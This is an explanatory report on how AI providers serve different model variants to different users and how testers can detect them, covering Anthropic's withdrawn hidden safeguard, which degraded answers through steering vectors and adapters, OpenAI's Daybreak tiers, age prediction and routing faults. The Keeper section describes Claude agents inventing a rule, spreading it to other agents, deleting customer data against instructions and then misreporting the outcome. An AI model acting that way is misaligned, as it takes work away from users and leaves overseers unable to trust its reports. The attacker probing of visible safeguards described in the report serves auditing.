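When a visible classifier fired in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead, and the app notified the user. Developers using the API got a refusal with a reason unless they had set up a fallback. On launch day, Anthropic's developer guide *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) listed refusal categories for cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but none for LLM development. That omission is consistent with a safeguard that developers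 were not supposed to notice.

More than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback, according to early Anthropic data from the launch, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. A novelist might never see a fallback notice, but a nursing student could see one several times in an evening, because Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked.

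Users saw the effect immediately. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions routed to Opus "sometimes comically" broad. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy". Bricken and colleagues had warned developers that the safeguards were deliberately conservative and would sometimes block harmless technical work.

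Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier on 7 August. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

That figure also shows how broad the first version was. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad ends). If so, roughly 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were false positives by Anthropic's own later standard. The company had accepted the false positives because avoiding them would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

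Some biology questions will remain hard to classify as harmless or dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A question about that venom could come from a pharmacist or from someone planning a poisoning. Fable 5 still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, now Opus 5.

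By the autumn similar rules covered Anthropic's cheaper models as well. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes them as follows.

| Type of request | Sent to Opus 5 | Sent to Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity | May fall back to Opus 4.8 | May fall back to Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Frontier LLM development | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
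| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

The user sees a notice and a label with the name of the model that answered. The conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses instead.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including saved memories, files and web pages, so two people who type the same question can get different models if one of them has attached a virology paper. Anthropic also says that its work on reducing false positives includes "account trust signals", so whether a request falls back may depend partly on who sent it. Anyone mapping a topic rule should test it in a fresh conversation, with memory off and no files, and repeat the test on more than one account.

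### The safeguard that users would not see

Anthropic originally chose a different method for requests about frontier LLM development. The relevant passage from the first version of the system card, reproduced by Willison (2026), covered topics such as pretraining pipelines (the systems that feed text to a new model in its first and longest stage of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic wrote that it would make Fable 5 less effective on these requests, through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, rather than fall back to another model. It also wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user."

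Prompt modification changes the text given to the model. For instance, a serving layer could add an instruction, hidden from the user, to answer only in general terms.

Steering works on the long list of numbers, *h*, that represents the text so far at each layer of the network. Developers can record the average of *h* over detailed expert answers and over vague ones, and subtract the first from the second. The result, *v*, points roughly from detailed to vague. When a classifier fires, the serving layer can add some of it:

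$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength of the push. At zero the model behaves normally.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning produces an adapter, often by adding the product of two thin matrices to one of the network's large ones:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. If *B* is 16 columns wide and *A* is 16 rows high, together they contain only 320,000, about 0.3% as many. A company can train such an adapter to weaken the model's answers on one subject and load it only for requests that a classifier selects.

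Anthropic did not say which of these it used for which requests, or how much worse the answers became. With all three, the model name on the screen would still be correct, since the model would run mostly on its original weights, but the user would get a different variant of it.

The original card explicitly rules out quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model, but Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes Fable 5 as doing this. The card lists distillation among the topics with visible safeguards, although distillation is easy to confuse with LLM development because both involve competitors.

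Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If they were of average size and traffic is measured in requests, they would send about 0.1% of all requests, and the safeguard would affect around 30% of theirs. If they were ten times larger than average, it would affect about 3%. Ordinary users would not have noticed the safeguard, and neither would a tester who sent Fable 5 a general set of exam questions.

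The passage was one paragraph in a 319-page document. Critics found it within hours and called it "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). On 10 June, Anthropic told *Fortune* it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right."

The revised card of 11 June states that flagged requests fall back to an Opus model, as they do for the other topics. Its list of changes says Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment properties of models with the earlier safeguards because it was no longer relevant. Anthropic later said the hidden version had run for the first two days. Nobody seems to have detected it by testing Fable 5 in that time, and the public knew about it because Anthropic had described it in writing.

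### Why Anthropic hid it, and why critics objected

In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic mainly argued that users can probe a visible safeguard for ways around it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. The company said an invisible safeguard can be narrower and produce very few false positives, which had let it release the model sooner.

The argument for not showing a notice is sound as far as it goes. An attacker who sees a notice knows immediately that a wording has failed. He can rephrase until the notice stops appearing, learning more precisely where the boundary lies with each attempt. To stop him, the company has to block some harmless requests that are close to the harmful ones. Without a notice, he can judge only by the quality of the answers, and a slightly weaker answer is hard to tell from a normal one. In WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have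 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said that the visible version would have to be broader and might trigger on more benign requests.

But hiding a safeguard also hides its mistakes. If a classifier notifies a student that it has flagged his harmless project, he can complain, rephrase or use another model. If it acts silently, he may spend a week following bad advice. He also won't report the error, so the company has less information to correct it. Outsiders therefore couldn't check Anthropic's claim of very few false positives.

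By September 2026, Anthropic listed frontier LLM development, along with biology and distillation, among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. It gave no numbers, and "lowest" may only mean lower than cybersecurity. Still, the listing suggests that a visible classifier for this topic had become fairly precise within about three months, and that the drawbacks of making it visible were manageable.

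A separate objection concerned evaluation. Will Brown, research lead at the AI startup Prime Intellect, told WIRED that secretly degrading the model could have hindered outside firms that test models for safety, performance and reliability. In an invented example, an evaluator gives Fable 5 a hundred machine-learning engineering tasks and gets 55 correct solutions. If fallbacks are visible, she may find that Opus answered 25 tasks and solved 5, so Fable 5 solved 50 of the other 75, or 67%. If the safeguard is hidden, she has only the 55% and can't tell whether the model is weak or restricted.

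This error matters most when the purpose of the test is to find out whether a model is dangerous. Governments might want to know whether a model can speed up AI research, and the hidden safeguard would have made Fable 5 look worse at that. The objection applies fully to everyone who tests the product as an ordinary customer. It applies less to evaluators who work with Anthropic, since the company gives some of them different versions of a model, including ones without training to be harmless.

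Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, argued that a model that becomes less capable without notifying its user is itself misaligned. He also asked why Anthropic did not use a visible classifier for AI research, as it did for biology. Anthropic later made this change.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the safeguard strengthened the case that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same.

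In the card, Anthropic justified the safeguard by citing the risk of speeding up developers whose systems might be just as dangerous but less well protected, and added that its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. It also told WIRED that it wanted to prevent foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips. Both reasons could be sincere, but the safeguard would still have protected Anthropic's business. The contents page of the revised card refers to the "initial version of our competitive use safeguards".

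Judged by the four questions for sorting cases, the June safeguard falls between an ordinary safety measure and a covert loyalty. Anthropic disclosed the rule, but affected users would not have known at the time that it was being applied to them and would have had little way to check.

### The sabotage claims of November 2026

Five months later many developers concluded that Anthropic was still doing it. On 24 November Pietro Schirano, chief executive of MagicPath, posted that Claude models used for research would "try to sabotage the work at every stage". The post got more than 2.5 million views, according to *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* (Faisal, 2026). Schirano also published a tool called DoNotSabotage, which sends such work to models from OpenAI or Google instead.

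Screenshots of the June system card spread with the complaints. Faisal called the excerpt unverified, but it matches the text Willison and Lambert had quoted at the time. The passage was genuine but out of date. According to Freedom Bunker, the original card was still on Anthropic's website without a note about the change, so a reader could easily have mistaken it for current policy.

A picture from Astropulse, who makes image models for pixel art, compared grids of sprites (small game images) from two models. The sprites from a model that Claude had helped build were broken after 24,000 training steps, while those from a model built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon were clean after only 4,000. Astropulse said that Claude had ignored explicit instructions, slowed the training and given the model too few high-resolution examples, while the tests passed and everything looked fine.

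The two runs were not a matched comparison. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that the Neon session had been "started on top of Claude". If so, Neon could have learned from Claude's code and failures. There was also only one run with each assistant, and such runs vary with chance and small choices along the way.

Selective posting also weakens a comparison like this. Suppose that any assistant ruins one long coding job in ten through ordinary mistakes, and that a second assistant usually fixes what the first one broke. If 10,000 developers each ran one such job, about 1,000 jobs would be ruined. Hundreds of developers could then post a picture like Astropulse's without any sabotage, while the 9,000 whose jobs went well would have no reason to post. A fairer test would start both assistants from the same code and instructions, run each at least ten times, and have someone score the results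 without knowing which assistant produced them.

Other complaints relied on audits by an AI system that had been told what to look for. Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the AI matchmaking company Keeper, had Neon check his company's code for sabotage by Claude. A developer called Wappy asked Neon to find where Claude Opus had put up "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense". Neon classified 142 of 413 Opus contributions, about a third, as "security theater". Without the same count for code by people or another model, it is impossible to tell whether that share is high.

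Leading questions produce false positives. Lamerton and Roger could recognise the ones in their audit because they had also run it on a model without a loyalty. Kozloski and Wappy could have run the same prompt on code Claude had never worked on.

Youssof Al Toukhi, who runs a mobile game studio, blamed Claude for writing 58 unwanted policies into his game and breaking ad tracking for 60% of his test players. His own audit attributed about 40 of the policies to AI agents and the rest to teammates or unbuilt defaults.

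Some users treated Claude's own words as proof. One pressed Claude about the Keeper story until it wrote, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop," though in the same answer it said it could not confirm or rule out a motive. A chatbot in a new conversation can't inspect its training or remember what another copy did on Keeper's servers, so Claude was commenting on the story the user had given it. Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, said in Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* that questioning a model about its own behaviour proves nothing, because chatbots almost always apologise, even for a good decision.

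Keeper's case is stronger than the others because Kozloski later published logs, though in redacted form and with a timeline that Neon had summarised. They describe a series of steps in October and November:

- On 20 October Keeper's machine-learning lead said to keep every preference about looks that members had listed, unless it hurt accuracy. Claude agreed. Within two hours its helper agents had labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set both ethnicity and skin tone aside.
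- On 22 October Claude told an engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. A review agent said a human should decide. The agent fixing the code deleted them anyway, and Claude reported having fixed "two real problems".
- On 19 November Claude drafted a message telling the lead that every preference was included.
- On 20 November a different AI agent applied the same rule to a new task.

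By Keeper's count, about 6.5% of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences completely. Nearly a quarter of these losses included other traits, because the code threw out a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone. Someone who had asked for light skin and blue eyes lost the preference for blue eyes too.

So Claude acted against its instructions and gave a false account of the result, but it is less clear whether it did so silently. Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski had invited to check the logs, noted that Claude told the engineer on 22 October that the fix dropped those preferences, and that the code went to review with a one-line mention of this. Nobody caught it. Kozloski said that no person reads every line at a company shipping about a million lines a week.

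None of this suggests a hidden variant for AI researchers. The June safeguard covered only frontier LLM development, not matchmaking software like Keeper's. The rule also removed preferences about features that the model didn't track, such as freckles, which looks more like a badly written filter than a plan. The logs are consistent with an agent that invented a rule, passed it to other agents and then misreported it. This is a serious product fault that could probably affect any customer with a similar project.

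Anthropic said something similar. Late on 27 November, Arbus wrote that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." He attributed the behaviour to "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". According to Soha, Arbus also said that the behaviour occurred outside machine-learning research, in Anthropic's internal work and in Opus 5.5, and that Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research when it serves its models. By 29 November, general newspapers had covered the denial, including Deccan Chronicle in *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026).

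The denial did not rule out every restriction, and Arbus confirmed that Anthropic had limited the AI research abilities of a newer model, Fable 5.2. Faisal describes these as limits on a narrow set of skills, applied in training and disclosed by the company. Because the limits are in the model's weights, they affect everyone who uses it, and there is no switch to notify users about. A researcher who runs into them would find the model poor at one kind of task, but comparing two accounts would not reveal the limits because both use the same model.

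Visible restrictions also caused some of the anger. Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, said that Claude's behaviour had interrupted his research in set theory, then clarified that he was criticising the measures against distillation. Users can see these blocks, which can stop someone who only wants to read Claude's full reasoning on a proof.

Anthropic's explanation fits Keeper's logs well, but Anthropic is the company being accused. Arbus asked Astropulse for session IDs, which would let Anthropic look up what had happened in those runs. Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur who posts as Beff Jezos, asked Anthropic for third-party benchmarks or audits showing that Claude does not sabotage machine-learning research, because, he said, the company had "done this in the past".

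## Variants chosen by account, plan, country or experiment

A tester needs an account with the right attribute to study a rule that depends on who is asking, and sometimes cannot get one. Companies openly use many such rules. They loosen safeguards for approved security firms, tighten them for teenagers, adapt products to national law and try new versions on a small share of users first. A tester has to know these rules before calling any other difference suspicious. Even when a difference seems to match a published rule, someone could be using the rule to hide a change that slants the answers of a few accounts. The tester therefore also has to check that the account has the attribute and that its answers differ in the way the company described.

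### Vetted customers

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, so the difference between them comes from the serving layer. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software, get Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Everyone else gets Fable 5, which made no progress on offensive hacking tasks when Anthropic tested it with the classifiers set to block. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in any session without a fallback. A tester should therefore find no difference between the two on ordinary questions but a very large one on questions about hacking.

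The model's name does not fully identify the variant. Anthropic planned to let some biology researchers use the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity safeguards in place. The launch post calls this variant Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another. A virologist and a network defender could therefore both be using "Mythos 5", with the virologist restricted on cybersecurity and the defender restricted on biology.

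Access also depended on the customer's plan. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise subscriptions until 22 June 2026. From 23 June it intended to charge subscribers extra for the model unless it had spare capacity. API customers had full access from the first day. Anthropic also temporarily suspended both models after the launch, so tests run on different dates may not compare the same products.

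OpenAI divides its security customers more finely. Its Daybreak programme gives approved teams "reduced refusals", meaning the models turn down fewer requests about things like malware. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, loosens the safeguards on general models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. In late November 2026, OpenAI's Daybreak help page listed these combinations, among others.

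| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the workspace also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
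| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak for the user or project. In the Codex app, the user also has to turn on a switch that is off by default. Two colleagues with the same model and approval can get different answers about a piece of malware because one of them forgot to turn on the switch.

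A model offered on one tier can refuse tasks that a model on another tier completes. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on RemoteExploitBench, where GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the test probably had about 20. Astra scored zero because of its safeguards, so its score is little evidence of what it could do without them.

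An outsider has almost no chance of testing GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to selected Red customers on 5 November 2026. The customer's organisation needs its own approval for the model, and each request must carry the key of a project with Red enabled and come from a trusted network address on the project's allowlist. According to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, a request from any other address fails with an error even if the key is valid, so an auditor could not use a borrowed key from her own office. The customer who lent it would also be breaking OpenAI's rule against sharing Daybreak access with third parties.

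Developers who send the same model name can also reach different models, because some names are aliases that OpenAI resolves to a particular model when the request arrives. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns developers that the result can change and depends on the customer's approved access. According to the same page, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw its cyber models from a user or a whole organisation after suspicious activity. In the API, the customer then gets an error code, which is easy to recognise. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has separate safeguards.

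### Government editions

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a custom set of models that only people working in classified environments can use (*Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*). Anthropic says the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and better understand intelligence and defence documents, cybersecurity data, and languages and dialects that matter to national security. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Anthropic had been supplying its ordinary Claude models to American intelligence and defence agencies since November 2024, through Amazon and the data company Palantir.

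The stated change is reasonable. An assistant for the public might treat a document marked "secret" as a leak and decline to summarise it, which would make it useless to an analyst whose job is to read such documents. The analyst knows she is using a special edition, and the difference serves her employer.

In its announcement, Anthropic gives no refusal rates, so the size of the change is unclear, and it does not say whether the models also refuse less on other subjects. It says that Claude Gov went through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models, but an outsider cannot open an account to check. An analyst who noticed something odd might break the law by publishing the transcript. An auditor outside government can therefore establish that a different variant exists and who may use it, but must rely on Anthropic or its customers for the rest.

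### Users who may be under 18

ChatGPT's age prediction, which OpenAI began rolling out on consumer plans on 20 January 2026, affects many more people. ChatGPT applies extra restrictions if a model estimates that an account's owner is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists restrictions on graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, depictions of self-harm, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* notes that the system followed OpenAI's announcement that it would allow adults some previously restricted material, which required a way to tell adults from minors first.

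The age estimate can overrule the date of birth a user gave at sign-up, and it can change later. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an account may move to the restricted version, ChatGPT for Teens, after its owner has used the adult version. The owner then gets an email and a prompt in the app. They can prove their age to an outside company, Persona, with a selfie or an identity document, and can see their age category in the account settings. This is better notice than most rules in this area provide, although individual answers need not mention the restriction.

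OpenAI says the prediction is not perfect, but neither page gives an error rate. That rate would help readers estimate how many restricted accounts belong to adults. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and the system catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the 900 adults. It would restrict 135 accounts, including 45 that belong to adults, or a third of the total. OpenAI has chosen to accept such mistakes by applying the safer version when it is unsure or has incomplete information.

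This default could easily mislead a tester, because a new account has no history and OpenAI has little information about its owner. The prediction also depends on the general topics of conversation. A researcher who opens two accounts, uses one for homework questions and the other for tax questions, and then asks both for a violent scene in a novel may get different scenes only because the earlier topics led to different age predictions. She should check every account's age category before and after the test. Where Persona verification is available, it removes the problem, because OpenAI stops predicting age for accounts whose age it has confirmed.

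### National versions

Varying a model by country is more contentious, because a government may be the one asking for the difference. OpenAI's programme for this, OpenAI for Countries, has ten projects planned for its first phase. On 6 February 2026, the company explained how it would adapt ChatGPT to individual countries in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*. It argued that few countries can build the most capable models themselves, and that governments want systems that fit their languages, laws and norms. It was already testing a version for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods.

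On the same day, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported for the news site Semafor that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate in the United Arab Emirates, on a version suited to the country's dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told him that the government would use it. A person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would not retrain the whole model, because that would cost too much, but would add layers to it by further training. If so, most of its weights would be the same as those of the model everyone else uses.

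OpenAI has stated several limits on such versions, some of which apply only to its own products. The red-line principles in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) apply to every deployment, including those for governments. They rule out using the models for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation, or eroding participation in civic life. For products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI says localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, it will state in each affected response what kind of information is missing and why, and it will mark anything it has added. OpenAI has also committed never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity.

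Critics have good reason to doubt that a model can follow a political line without changing the balance of facts it presents. An answer about a jailed dissident can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead by what it omits. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* treats the deal as evidence that these models are cultural products as well as technology. If that is right, a small change of emphasis could matter a lot once officials rely on the system every day. The ownership is also awkward. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser, and MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025.

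In the company's favor, the global ChatGPT would stay available in the UAE and show a notice wherever local law blocks an answer, so users would at least know that something is missing and could look elsewhere. If OpenAI refused to adapt, users might turn to chatbots that make no such promises, or to openly available models that run on their own computers. Albergotti points out that Facebook, Google and Apple have long removed material to operate in some countries. He expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media, partly because people can trick a chatbot out of its restrictions. An edition for officials also leaves the public version unchanged.

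Which of OpenAI's promises apply to the Emirati version depends on who offers it. The promises about factual balance and notices cover what OpenAI provides directly to consumers. If G42 or a ministry ran the edition for civil servants, only the red lines would clearly apply, and it is unclear from the February post whether a slant towards the monarchy would cross them. The commitment on system messages would also help little, because OpenAI would be changing this edition by training.

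OpenAI has since expanded its work with the Emirati state. In early November 2026, Emirati organisations signed four agreements with the company, according to *Абу-Даби подписал с OpenAI четыре соглашения о переводе госуправления на ИИ* (2026). One is a five-year contract to bring OpenAI's models into government, business and education. In a pilot at Abu Dhabi's food safety authority, a system already checks food import applications against the regulations, while officials remain responsible for the decision. The article mentions no special version of ChatGPT, so it is unclear what became of the one Albergotti described.

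A tester can check the consumer promise by asking the same question from inside and outside the country and looking for material omitted without notice. She would need an official's help to examine a government edition. Answers might also differ simply because they come from different machines. Gulf News' *80% of young adults use ChatGPT weekly, OpenAI executive says* (2026) reports that the UAE is the third region, after the United States and Europe, where OpenAI's models can process requests locally.

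### Staged rollouts

Some users get a different variant only because a change has not reached everyone yet. In a staged rollout, a company sends a small share of traffic to a new version, watches for problems and increases the share in steps, perhaps from 1% to 10%, 50% and then 100%. Engineers call the first group a canary, and companies seldom tell users that they are in it. Staged rollouts are meant to limit the damage from a faulty version, whereas A/B tests are meant to compare versions.

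A rollout can also reach countries at different times. ChatGPT's age prediction reached the European Union some weeks after its launch elsewhere, so in late January 2026, people in the United States and Germany who used ChatGPT in the same way could have been under different rules.

Canary groups are good at catching crashes. If a service handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5% produces about 50 failures a day in that group instead of the expected 10. Slightly worse answers don't show up in failure counts. Someone has to read or score them, and even then they are hard to tell from ordinary ones.

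### The requests Anthropic sent to the wrong servers

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic had a fault of this second kind, which it described in detail in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025). On 5 August, its routing began sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a coming feature, a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. The answers to those requests were worse as a result.

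The fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share of requests affected reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

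Some users had many requests misrouted because the routing was "sticky": once a wrong server had answered a request, the same server was likely to get the follow-ups. Suppose 100 people each send 50 messages and 16% of the messages go to the wrong server. Without stickiness, nearly everyone gets about eight poor answers. With complete stickiness, 16 people get 50 poor answers each and the other 84 get none. The total is the same, but in the second case most users would have no problem to report.

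The share of misrouted requests also varied by where people bought access. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A developer who tested Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI would almost certainly have found it working normally while Claude Code users were complaining.

Two other faults overlapped with this one. From 25 August, a configuration error on some of Anthropic's servers with Google's AI chips made the models occasionally produce Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious mistakes in code. At about the same time, a change to the way Claude picks its next word triggered a hidden bug in the software that prepares models for those chips, which sometimes excluded the most probable word. The bug's effect depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on, so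 the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed this bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models. In both cases the models' weights were sound, and the errors came from how Anthropic ran the models.

Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic could not distinguish the first complaints from the usual grumbling and opened an investigation only in late August. It deployed a fix for the routing on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own platform by 16 September. The company had small canary groups, spot checks, benchmarks and safety evaluations, and its account gives several reasons why they failed:

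- The evaluations did not capture what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake.
- The results were noisy, and Anthropic admits that it relied on them too heavily.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.
- Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which looked like random decline.
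- When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a standard change in load balancing.

Random variation can hide a routing error from a benchmark. Suppose a model normally answers 70% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly, but only 60% when a question goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of the questions are misrouted, the model loses about one correct answer, while chance alone moves the score by about 14 answers up or down between runs. Even if 16% are misrouted, the expected loss is 16 answers, roughly the size of the ordinary variation. The benchmark can detect the loss only if its questions pass through the live service. Anthropic said that it would now run its quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and that it had developed tests that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones.

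Because routing is sticky, fifty questions in one conversation may amount to a single test. If a fault affects 16% of new conversations, an outside tester needs 18 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 0.8%, she needs about 370. She should also record the time and platform of each test. A fault tied to a conversation would probably disappear when the user started a new one, while a rule that selects accounts would affect the same user again. This difference is useful evidence but not conclusive, because companies' account-based experiments are just as persistent.

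Anthropic took weeks to find the fault, even though it had the weights, the server records and strong reasons to look, and thousands of programmers were reporting the problem. A deliberate variant would probably be harder to find. If it reached only forty officials and gave fluent, mostly accurate answers, it would produce very few complaints, and someone inside the company might be working to hide it. But individual users noticed the decline before Anthropic's evaluations detected it, which suggests that pooled reports from many accounts can reveal changes that a central benchmark misses.

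Anthropic's account of the faults is credible because it is specific and embarrassing to the company. Willison welcomed the detail but said that Anthropic's reputation for reliability had suffered. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, also appreciated the detail but called it "the minimum level of transparency". He guessed that the long-context servers ran a differently trained model, which Anthropic neither confirms nor denies in its account. If he was right, the affected users had a different model under the same name. Anthropic also stated that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders have to take that on trust, because deliberately reducing quality at busy hours could have produced much the same complaints.

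### Known differences between users

The table brings together the documented cases, including the model differences by plan in ChatGPT.

| Selecting attribute | Example | Difference in behaviour | Notice to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted partner | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity safeguards | Separate names, a public announcement and a notice at each fallback |
| Approval and a switch | Daybreak Blue on GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals under the same model name | Public help page and a visible switch in the Codex app |
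| Approved organisation, project and network | GPT-6 Cyber | A model with special training and fewer refusals | Public documentation, and an error for outside addresses |
| Work in a classified environment | Claude Gov | Fewer refusals on classified material | Public announcement without figures |
| Estimated age | ChatGPT for Teens | Less violent, sexual and other sensitive content | Email and prompt when an adult account moves, plus a label in settings |
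| Plan | GPT-5.6 Luna for free ChatGPT users, GPT-6 Sol on eligible higher plans | A different model | Public help page |
| Local law | Global ChatGPT in the UAE | Some content missing | OpenAI promises a notice in each affected response |
| National edition for students | Estonian pilot | Local curricula and teaching methods | Public announcement |
| National edition for government | Reported UAE version | Local dialect, possible content limits and political line | Unclear |
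| Experiment or staged rollout | Early tests of GPT-5 in ChatGPT | A new model or personality | Usually none |
| Chance, through a fault | Sonnet 4 in August and September 2025 | Worse answers, often for a whole conversation | Detailed public account on 17 September, weeks after complaints began |

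## Reading labels, logs and notices that name the model

The easiest evidence for a tester to get is what the product itself shows about which model answered. Nearly all of it comes from the provider's serving layer, the same software that chose the variant. A provider that wanted to hide a variant could put any name in these records, so seeing the expected name proves little. An unexpected name is much better evidence, because a provider has no obvious reason to report a substitution that never happened. Testers can use these records to find faults, cost cutting and partly disclosed rules, but would probably miss a careful deception.

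### Notices, labels, fields and logs

The first thing to look for is a notice on the screen. The provider decides which events produce one and how to word it. Claude's fallback notice names the model that took over. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a post on Vaughan's blog about Codex, quotes a vaguer notice that OpenAI's Codex has shown: "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk. Responses may take longer." A user would expect a delay, but Vaughan links the banner to a classifier that sends requests to an older model. The absence of a notice is even weaker evidence, since a company can start rerouting people before it has built the notices.

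Labels are easy to misread because a product can have two. The label in the model menu shows what the user chose, while a label on an answer should show which model wrote it. Vaughan (2026), in *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem*, reported in June that ChatGPT's Plus and Go subscribers got 160 GPT-5.5 messages every three hours, after which a "mini" model answered while the screen still showed GPT-5.5. He cites OpenAI's documentation for the mechanism. If he is right about the screen, that label showed only the user's choice.

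Even an accurate label may name only the weights, not the configuration. Under OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for instance, two requests can both be correctly labelled "GPT-5.6 Sol" and still get different refusal behaviour. A tester should record the effort level, the tools, any system prompt she supplied and any access setting with the model name.

A program that calls an API gets back a structured record containing the answer and usually a field with the model's name. The serving layer fills in this field, often with more detail than the screen shows, such as a version date. But some records only repeat the name that the customer sent. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, surveyed the logs of eleven cloud platforms, routers and gateways (software through which an organisation sends its requests to AI models). Amazon's CloudTrail log records the model that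 the caller requested, whereas its Bedrock router reports the model it picked, in a field called invokedModelId. A tester can check an unfamiliar field by requesting a general name and seeing whether a more specific one comes back. If the same general name comes back, the field may only be repeating the request.

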